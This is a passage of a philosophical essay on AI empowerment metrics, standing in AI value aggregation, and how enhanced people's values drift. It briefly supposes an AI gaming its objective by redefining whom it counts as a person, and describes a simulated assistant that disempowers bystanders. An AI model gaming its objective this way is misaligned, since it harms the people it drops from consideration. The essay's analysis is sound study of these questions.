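Here I₁ is the first person's power in bits, and so on. Each person adds a term to the sum that halves with each bit of power she gains, so someone with 0 bits adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2, and someone with 3 bits adds 1/8. The sum therefore measures total powerlessness, and the minus sign makes the score rise as powerlessness falls.

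Heitzig and Potham chose this form because they worry mainly that people will lose power. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score, and adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. The full formula multiplies each person's power by an inequality parameter, which is 1 in the version above. At 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one loses hers, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. At 3, even unlimited gains to seven others could not.

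Cannell wonders whether an AI could instead calculate empowerment as if humanity were a single coordinated agent. Ten people who each control one on-off switch would then have 10 bits of empowerment together, but so would a group of ten in which one person controls all ten switches. If each switch is worth one bit of individual power, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the first group about −2.3 and the second about −3.2. The score is lower when power is concentrated, which matters if a few posthumans might end up controlling nearly everything.

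The formula still needs a list of people, and whether that list includes the dead can determine whether a death lowers or raises P. Suppose the population consists of Ana and one friend, with 1 bit each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. Then the friend dies. If the AI still counts her, at 0 bits, the sum rises to 1.5 and P falls to about −0.58. If the AI no longer counts her, the sum falls to 1/2 and P rises to 1.

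In the comments on Cannell's essay, Steven Byrnes points out that a person distressed by someone else's helplessness can feel better by helping, by avoiding thinking about it, or by deciding that the helpless person doesn't matter. An AI that could change whom it counts as a person might also find the last option easiest.

An obvious remedy is to keep counting the dead at 0 bits. This wouldn't distort choices about the living, because each person who has already died adds the same amount to the sum whatever the AI does. But it would make births look worse. Suppose a couple have 3 bits each, for a score of 2. If they have a baby, who starts with 0 bits, the score falls to about −0.3. It recovers only to 1.4 when the child grows up and also has 3 bits, and it falls again, permanently, when the child dies. An AI guided by this score alone would discourage the couple from having children unless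 a child made others much more powerful. Cannell's worry about a fixed list therefore also applies to this formula, even though it doesn't name specific people.

If the AI instead counted everyone who might ever live, scoring each person at 0 bits until birth, a birth would leave the total score unchanged, and the score would rise as the child gained power. The AI would therefore have a reason to bring as many people into existence as it could. Heitzig and Potham derived the formula for a given set of people, so it doesn't determine which of these rules to use. They think problems of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise in very large contexts. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), said that these problems might arise "just like with any other alignment approach".

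### What can happen to those left out

An agent that serves one population may unintentionally harm everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a test of this in small simulated grids, where an assistant learned to increase one user's empowerment while the user and a bystander pursued their own goals. Boxes blocked some paths. Some assistants could push and pull the boxes, and others could move any box from a distance.

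The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, and compared this with her influence alongside a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. She had less influence with the trained assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. Suppose Ana could still choose among the eight doors in her corridor, but her neighbour's assistant, without anyone wishing her harm, had moved the furniture so that they all led to the same room. Her empowerment would fall from 3 bits to zero.

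How often harm occurred varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in identical grids, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. This suggests that designers could prevent much of the harm by choosing a better objective. The simulated people were much simpler than real ones, and the bystander never learned to resist or negotiate, as a real neighbour might. If an AI served only people alive now, everyone born later would be a bystander, and people who don't exist yet can't resist or negotiate either. In this respect, the simulation may fit future generations better than it fits neighbours.

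### Whose wishes to extrapolate

To try to avoid fixing human values in advance, Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, to the extent that their wishes would agree. This resembles David Lewis's test for a single person's values, applied to a whole population. Yudkowsky's motivation was partly fairness, since he thought an AI's programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

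Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's statement that the process should begin with the volition "of humankind" and asks which humans this includes. He calls this the question of standing. Those with standing have their ethical views included in the process that determines how an AI will act. Designers must also decide how to find out people's views and how to combine them.

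Baum argues that designers can't leave the AI to work out who has standing. Any process for deciding this must begin with somebody's views, which raises the problem of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Political theorists call a similar difficulty the boundary problem of democracy.

Even among people alive today, it is difficult to decide who counts. Excluding dangerous people requires defining who is dangerous, and ideas about madness have changed greatly over the centuries. Excluding children under 15 would leave out about a quarter of humanity, although parents with standing would speak for them to some extent. Baum thinks future generations are at greater risk of being left out, because people tend to give less weight to the future. The Earth may remain habitable for a few billion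 years, so future people could vastly outnumber those who decided for them. He also lists animals, ecosystems, extraterrestrials, posthumans and AIs as candidates for standing.

A defender of extrapolated volition could reply that the process may end up including those it leaves out at the start. Yudkowsky would initially give all living humans equal weight, and the process could then adopt another weighting if they would want that on reflection. Many people care about their descendants and animals, and might care more if they were better informed. This is a reasonable hope, but it makes those left out depend on the generosity of those included, as women once depended on the generosity of men.

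The starting date could matter even more than the starting list. An AI that extrapolated the wishes of people alive today would probably reject a future in which everyone wanted only power. If it began five hundred years later, with posthumans who already wanted only power, they might just use any added knowledge to find better ways to get it. In a related argument, Cannell expects an AI that followed extrapolated volition to prevent suicide, partly because most surviving future selves would not want to die. By the same reasoning, if competition left mostly power-seekers alive, the surviving selves would mostly favour power.

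Writers on the long-term future usually include more than the human species. Bostrom defines existential risk by reference to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosopher Toby Ord uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. On these definitions, biological humans could disappear without a catastrophe if their successors made good use of the future. But Bostrom also counts it as a catastrophe if intelligent life survives but permanently loses most of its potential for desirable development. A future of posthumans who wanted only power might be such a catastrophe, but judging whether it was would require a standard for what is desirable, which a wide definition of humanity doesn't provide.

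### Copies that vote

If uploads count as part of the human population, one upload could become the majority by copying herself. If every copy does the same, the total doubles each time. After 33 doublings there would be about 8.6 billion of her, more than the eight billion people alive now. If each doubling took three days, this would take a little over three months. After 40 doublings she would have more than 99 per cent of the votes. She would need enough computers to run the copies, but she might need to run each one only long enough for it to vote.

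Parents can also produce voters, but slowly, and their children often disagree with them, whereas copies start with exactly the same values as the original. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that we need ethics to tell good manipulations from bad ones. Giving women the vote also changed the result of adding up society's values, and few people now object. The upload's majority seems wrong because it adds no new point of view. Baum also considers whether AI ethics should use something other than social choice, since social choice is so easy to manipulate.

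Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't count votes, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Copies with a great deal of power would hardly change the score, so making them would gain an upload no extra influence over the AI. But the formula gives most weight to those with the least power. If an upload with 3 bits of power made copies with 0 bits, a small gain in power for one copy would raise the score eight times as much as the same gain for the original. The AI would have a reason to prevent the copying, but once the copies existed, it would favour giving them resources before almost anyone else. An upload could exploit this by making copies with nothing of their own.

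Copies could instead share a single vote, so that 8.6 billion of them would have no more say than the person they came from. This seems fair on the day of the copying, but after a century apart, two copies might be as different as sisters, and each could reasonably ask for a full vote. An upload could also get around the rule by creating near-copies and calling them her children. A rule that gave a vote to each child but not to each copy would need a standard for how much a child must differ from its parent.

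### Values or descent

We could respond to these difficulties by defining the human population by its values, but then human values would survive by definition. A posthuman would belong to the population if she cared about the kinds of things that we care about, whatever her body was made of. Old Ana would have left the population when she stopped caring about music and friends for their own sake, and her copies would have no vote either. If every music lover but one became a power-seeker, the whole human population would still love music, because it would consist of that one person.

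Defining the population by descent avoids this, because people remain members however much they change. But in the imaginary world at the start, 90 billion of the 100 billion descendants no longer care about music or friendship. If those 90 billion want only power, and "human values" means whatever most members of the population want, then human values have become a desire for power, and the posthumans could truthfully say that society follows the values of nearly everyone in it.

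Combining the two definitions doesn't help much. We could require members to descend from humans and be capable of friendship, but old Ana may still be capable of it. If we required them to want friendship, we would be back to a definition by values.

A better answer is to use one group to define human values and another to judge whether those values have survived. The standard could be what people alive at some date value, including what they would value on fuller reflection. We could then apply it to everyone who descends from them, including uploads and copies. Human values could be lost under this definition, since descendants stay in the population when they change, and no number of copies could alter the standard. By this test, 10 per cent of the descendants in the imaginary world have kept human values. The other 90 billion have not, though they might still deserve a good life and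 a say in how they live.

One objection is that this standard gives a single generation too much authority. If people in 1700 had set it, it might have included many of their prejudices. Reflection would remove some of these, though perhaps not all, because many prejudices rest on false beliefs. We can also use the standard to say that a value has disappeared without claiming that anyone was entitled to prevent it, just as a historian can say that a religion died out without wishing to bring it back.

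Another suggestion is to count new values as human if they developed out of the old ones. Byrnes wants something like this when he says that later values should grow out of human ones instead of replacing them at random. This test allows for moral progress, which a fixed list of today's opinions would not. But Ana's values also developed out of earlier ones, through hundreds of steps that she approved. Approval at each step therefore can't be enough on its own, and we would also have to compare her final values with her original ones.

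The choice of scope matters most when some descendants keep their values and others don't. If all our remaining descendants were posthumans who had come to want only power, human values would have disappeared whether we counted individuals or shares, and whether we counted a billion copies as one individual or as a billion.

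## When it is right to change preferences during enhancement

At forty, Ana would hate the life she leads at the end of the story. By then, she would refuse a treatment to restore her love of music, because she would consider music a waste of her evenings. At each point she approves of her current values and rejects her values at the other, so what she says she wants depends on when we ask.

Some changes in what people choose don't raise this problem. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety. She may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only her body has changed. Some economists and philosophers explain every change of preference this way. Pettigrew doubts that this works for someone who doesn't want to be a parent, adopts a child, and then cares more about that child than about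 his earlier life. It is hard to name anything he wanted equally before and after the adoption that would explain both preferences. It is also hard to do this for Ana, unless she still wants the money for music.

### Deciding by present values

In *Destiny and Desire* (2021), the philosopher Russell Blackford argues that people plausibly have no alternative to choosing by their current values. He considers the possibility of choosing by objective values instead, using the example of the writer Ted Chu, who wants humanity to create "cosmic beings" far beyond our understanding and treats human happiness as only a means to that end. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt such a goal unless it serves values they already have, and he doubts that the idea of a goal that binds us regardless of what we want is coherent. Philosophers who believe in objective values would disagree and ask which Ana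 is right, but she would still have to work that out with the mind she had at the time.

Blackford argues that deciding by present values would rule out treatments that change them only if people valued keeping all their values as they are, and most don't. They have children, join the army or study classical music, knowing that this will change what they care about. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he were a little less serious. Spending more time with his friend Gail would gradually make him more like her, and if he decides by his present values, he will choose that change.

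Giang can see from Gail roughly what he would become. Blackford uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure to explain why this matters. Someone training to be a doctor aspires to a way of life she has seen other people lead. Radical enhancement is more like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", but much riskier, because there are no role models, mentors or self-help books. Blackford concludes that people should reach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, stopping regularly to take stock.

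The first people to be enhanced would then become role models for the rest. They would be more useful as evidence of what the treatments do than as judges of whether to have them. The old Ana could truthfully tell a younger patient that she has no regrets, but the patient would learn more from hearing that Ana hadn't been to a concert for decades.

Blackford also applies the argument to whole societies. If our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. This is a good reason for some humility, but we judge those changes by values that the changes themselves gave us. Posthumans who wanted only power could use the same argument to claim that we would have been wrong to stop them. Openness to change therefore needs some limit. Blackford suggests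 one when he says that enhancement should at least not undermine people's empathy and social bonds, which he assumes we all value. By that standard, Ana's treatments went wrong when she came to value her old friends only for their usefulness.

### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit makes a stronger case for the earlier self in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will automatically give away the land, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. When he asks for her consent in middle age, she may feel that only the young man could release her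 from the promise, and that he is no longer there to do so.

Ana at forty could ask a friend for a similar promise, to block any treatment that would end her love of music. It is not obvious that the friend should keep the promise if a richer and cleverer Ana later asks to be released from it. The nobleman's request is persuasive partly because the peasants need the land and his ideals are attractive. Suppose instead that a selfish young landowner fears he will become generous, and makes his wife promise to stop him from ever giving land away. Most people would think her duty to keep that promise much weaker. If so, the earlier self has some claim, but the merit of his ideals matters at least as much. In Ana's case no one else's needs are at stake, so her friend's duty would rest almost entirely on her earlier self's claim.

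In Pettigrew's own version, which is closer to ordinary life, Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity when he retires, although he knows that by then he will want to leave the money to his children. If people always had to follow their earlier plans, they could not act on new preferences, and Pettigrew sees no clear reason why the "dead hand of the past" should constrain us so much.

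### Being glad afterwards

We could let the later self decide instead, since she has to live with the result and knows what it is like. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people without removing options, such as listing healthy food first on a menu. A nudge passes the test if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all relevant evidence, enough time to reflect, and no errors in reasoning (Pettigrew 2022, *Nudging for changing selves*).

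L. A. Paul and Sunstein noticed that this test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge changes what the person values. In Pettigrew's example, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt a child, although he is firmly against it. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad he adopted, even after he learns what the government did. The pressure passes the test, yet it seems incompatible with his autonomy. If an AI rewrote someone to want only power, that person would be glad of the change too. Approval can't show that a treatment was right if the treatment itself produced the approval.

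Later approval can also mislead people who make their own choices. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls deciding on the basis of expected approval "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It seems sensible for someone who makes herself go for a run on a cold evening. But Pettigrew, adapting one of Harman's examples, describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she didn't wait. But that is a bad reason to conceive now.

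Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule out the government's pressure and Gandhi's pill, but Pettigrew argues that this test fails too. His example of Cheragh, a novelist, shows one way it could fail. If Cheragh writes the novel she has been planning, the work will raise her literary standards above the level of the book, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, and she will wish she had. She has to do one or the other, and she won't later approve of either. A treatment that sharpened Ana's hearing could put her in the same position if it made all existing music sound crude.

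### Not knowing what it would be like

Paul doubts that either self can decide in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Her *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that people can't understand until they have them, and that change the standards by which people judge them. Ana can't estimate how good posthuman music would be for her, because she has never heard any. She also doesn't know whether to rate it by her present tastes or by those she would have afterwards.

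Paul suggests that people can instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. That may be enough for someone curious about parenthood. It helps Ana less, because she would discover something new whether a treatment ended her love of music or deepened it. She also needs some idea of which discoveries would be worth making, and she has only her present values to judge that by.

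### Giving each self a vote

Pettigrew would count the preferences of both the self before enhancement and the self after it. He treats a person as a group of successive selves who may want different things. Each self gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. Whoever decides should use a weighted average of these numbers.

Suppose that the present Ana rates staying as she is at 10 and enhancement at 4, while the enhanced Ana would rate them at 3 and 12. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, the averages are:

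Staying: 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w

Enhancing: 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w

The two are equal when w is 0.6. Ana should have the treatment if her present self has less weight than that, and stay as she is if it has more.

This simple version counts the enhanced Ana's rating of staying, although she will never exist if Ana stays. When Pettigrew rates an outcome, he counts only the future selves who would exist if it happened. If Ana's values would not change without the treatment, her later self would also rate staying at 10, so staying would score 10 whatever the weights. Enhancement would score higher only if the present self's weight were below 0.25.

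| Weight of the present self | Enhancing | Staying, if the enhanced Ana votes on it | Staying, if only selves who would exist vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 10 |

So at a weight of 0.5, one way of counting implies that Ana should have the treatment and the other implies that she should refuse it, although nobody's ratings have changed.

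The weights are also hard to set. If every self counted equally and Ana had a new self each decade, two centuries would contain 20 later selves, and the present one would have less than 5 per cent of the vote. The later selves in a long enough life would always outvote the one deciding whether to live it. Parfit defended caring less about later selves who have less in common with us psychologically. On that view, the old Ana would count for little when Ana decides at forty, which would help protect her love of music. But the young Ana could also use it as an excuse to leave the old one poor or ill.

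Weighting doesn't fully solve the problem of brainwashing either. In the simple version, if a treatment delighted the later self so much that she rated enhancement at 100, the present self would need a weight of more than 0.94 to refuse it. One remedy Pettigrew discusses is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1, so that neither gains influence by having stronger feelings. But this ignores real differences in how much the two selves care. The brainwashed self also still gets some weight, so we would need a way to tell which changes produce a self who should get any.

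### When someone else makes the change

One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposes that a powerful AI should follow the rule "never without my permission". It would behave like a computer assistant that notices what someone is trying to do, offers to help, and waits for an answer. The rule would forbid the AI from rewriting people so that they hoard power. It would also give the AI a clear rule to follow when a person's preferences change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means in that situation.

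The commenter JenniferRM describes a hard case for an AI that exists to empower people. She imagines spending 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding she has had enough and wants to die. Cannell replies that an AI devoted only to empowering her would not want her to give up, although by then she might be powerful enough to ignore it. An AI that served all of humanity might accept some deaths, because they would hardly reduce humanity's total power.

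The reply is that the design has failed if people have to overpower or bargain with the AI to get something they might validly want. The same would apply to anyone who wanted slightly less power than she could have. Cannell answers that nobody would need to bargain, because the AI would be designed to give people more choice. But it would also be designed to preserve their future choices, and choosing to die would eliminate those.

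Cannell also argues that any AI with the right goals would prevent suicide. He imagines Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray strikes his brain and causes a benign tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this. Afterwards, he would probably accept a treatment that removed the effects. Cannell extends the argument to suicidal thinking in general, because he believes that suffering causes it and that nearly everyone would choose to end their suffering without dying if they thought they could.

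The argument is convincing for Bob. It also fits many people in a crisis, whose wish to die often passes, especially if they get help. It is less convincing for JenniferRM's imagined self, who has no tumour and may not be suffering. If she were offered a cure and replied that there was nothing to cure, Cannell could appeal only to what she had wanted earlier. Another commenter points out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and considers it the right choice in some situations. A third commenter describes the nightmare of a person who wants to die, can't, and feels steadily worse.

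Bob's case is easy because his earlier and later selves would agree about the cure. Other cases divide them:

| Person | Would the earlier self have objected to the change? | Would the later self accept a reversal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob, after the cosmic ray | Yes | Probably |
| The woman who has had enough after 500 years | Perhaps not | Probably not |
| The man whose government pressed him to adopt | Yes | No |
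| The old Ana | Yes, to the result, though she agreed to every step | No |

Cannell says that Bob's earlier desire to live outweighs his later desire to die, no matter when the ray strikes. If the earlier wish were enough by itself, it would also justify forcing the old Ana to love music again. That implication fits badly with Cannell's view that locking in people's less durable values could be disastrous. He would do better to rely on the agreement between the two Bobs, but then the argument would no longer cover someone who refuses the cure after considering the matter.

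The consent rule would leave the old Ana alone, which seems right. But she consented to all her treatments, so the rule would also have allowed them.

### Wants that adapt and wants that others plant

Consent means less when a person agrees to a change because she has no good alternative. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form in response to what they can get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who have long lived with poverty or discrimination may come to accept very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that others have treated them well.

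Pettigrew's example of Aneri shows how looking only for the best fit between a person and her life could mislead someone choosing a career. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or a police officer, which would frustrate her as she is now. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her today. If we considered only fit, we would advise her to take the job that would change her. Enhancement could make such a fit much easier to produce. An employer offering dull work could pay for a treatment that made Ana enjoy it, instead of making the work less dull.

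Not every adaptation is suspect. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their desires to fit what is possible. There is also no reason to assume that the people with paraplegia in Bostrom's example are deceiving themselves. One rough test is whether the old desire would come back if the option did. The fox would probably eat the grapes if they hung lower. But this test could give the wrong result after a thorough treatment. If the treatment had removed Ana's wish to hear music completely, she wouldn't even go to a free concert next door. For enhancement, it is therefore more useful to ask what options she had when she agreed to the treatment. If she gave up wanting concerts because she couldn't afford them, someone might have lowered the ticket price instead.

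How preferences are changed also matters. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two colleagues. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value her work above everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so their dean has brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. Both women now fully endorse the way they live. Mele thinks their histories make Ann autonomous in a way that Beth is not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values.

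The old Ana resembles Ann more than Beth, because she considered each treatment before agreeing to it. She would be more like Beth if the clinic had known that its treatments often ended people's love of music and had not told her. Pettigrew considers the worry that nudges often work only if people don't notice them. An unnoticed nudge on a cafeteria menu may be harmless, but secrecy is much harder to defend for a treatment that changes what someone lives for. If a treatment works only on people who don't know its purpose, that is a strong reason not to use it.

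### Children and people not yet born

Every upbringing changes a child's values, though young children can't consent to this. Blackford notes that children generally want to grow up, even if they dimly sense that their priorities will change, so they at least aspire to some of the change. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that adults should protect the choices she will be able to make when she grows up.

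This resembles Cannell's case for giving people options, and it is more convincing for a child, who doesn't yet know what she will want. But parents can't provide only options. Teaching their daughter the violin leaves her less time for other things, though she may learn to love it. An open future works better as a limit on what parents may do than as their whole aim. That limit would favour treatments for health and memory, which help with many kinds of life, over one that made a child permanently devoted to music or to her parents' wishes.

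Approval afterwards is an even weaker guide for people designed before birth, because their parents could choose a child who would approve of the design. A generation designed to want only power might be grateful for having been designed that way. These people also could not always say that different values would have been better for them, because other people might have been born instead if their parents had chosen differently. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

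It doesn't follow that parents may design whomever they like. Deborah has a good reason to wait three months to conceive, even though waiting would lead to a different child being born and wouldn't make any particular child better off. Similarly, parents could have good reason not to create someone incapable of friendship, even if that person would never miss it.

Genes, schools and advertisements would shape children's values even if nobody designed those values, but deliberate design could give one generation much more control over the next. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned that power over human nature would be the power of some people over others, and that a generation which fully achieved it would rule all those that followed. People designed never to question their values could not even want to change them, whereas the nobleman's wife can still break her promise.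 Designers should therefore leave people able to revise what they value, although such people can also drift towards wanting only power.

### A hundred approved steps

Four safeguards would prevent many of these wrongs. The person should understand the treatment as well as anyone can, be able to reverse it, change in small steps, and know what the people treating her are trying to achieve. Ana's case seems to meet them fairly well. Nobody deceived her, and each step was small enough for her to consider with the mind she had at the time. She still became someone she would, at forty, have refused to become.

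The philosopher Warren Quinn published a puzzle with a similar structure in 1990. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current with 1,001 settings, starting at zero. Each week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each increase seems worth the money. Eventually he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. He finds out that he has made a mistake, but Ana doesn't, because her steps also changed the values she would have used to recognise one.

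Suppose that Ana refuses any treatment that would remove more than 5 per cent of the love of music she has at the time, and that each treatment removes exactly 5 per cent. After 14 treatments she has less than half of her original love of music left, and after 90 she has about 1 per cent, although she would have refused any single treatment that took half. She could prevent this by also comparing each result with her starting point. If she refused to fall below 80 per cent of her original love of music, she would stop after four treatments.

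A fixed starting point, however, gives the forty-year-old Ana a permanent veto, which brings back the dead hand of the past. She might come to care less about music for a good reason, such as having a child or discovering that she prefers to paint. If she instead compared herself with the person she was fifty years earlier, she could lose 20 per cent of her remaining interest in music each half-century, or 59 per cent over two hundred years. The loss would be slower but could end up just as large. Blackford's regular stocktakes have the same weakness if people look back only as far as the last one.

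The right to reverse a treatment is also of little use if the treatment removes the wish to reverse it. Pettigrew's discussion of temptation suggests a better arrangement. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he has logged on, he wants to spend thirty, and afterwards he wishes he had spent only five. We readily side with his earlier and later selves against the one in between, so it seems reasonable for him to install an app that logs him off. A permanent enhancement leaves no such later self, because the earlier preferences never return.

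A treatment that wore off would supply one. Ana could be enhanced for a year, return to her previous state for a month, and decide then whether to do it again. She would know something about what the enhanced life was like, which is part of what Paul says people lack when they choose. If each treatment wore off separately, she would go back only one step, so every few decades she would have to let them all wear off together.

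This wouldn't work for every enhancement. Some changes may be impossible to undo, and an ordinary mind might make little sense of its posthuman memories. Ana also wouldn't be quite the woman she was at forty, after so many years of living differently. But she would again be able to love music in the old way, and she could go to a concert before making up her mind. If she then chose to return to a life of gathering power, her choice would be much better evidence of a real preference than her contentment before the reversal.
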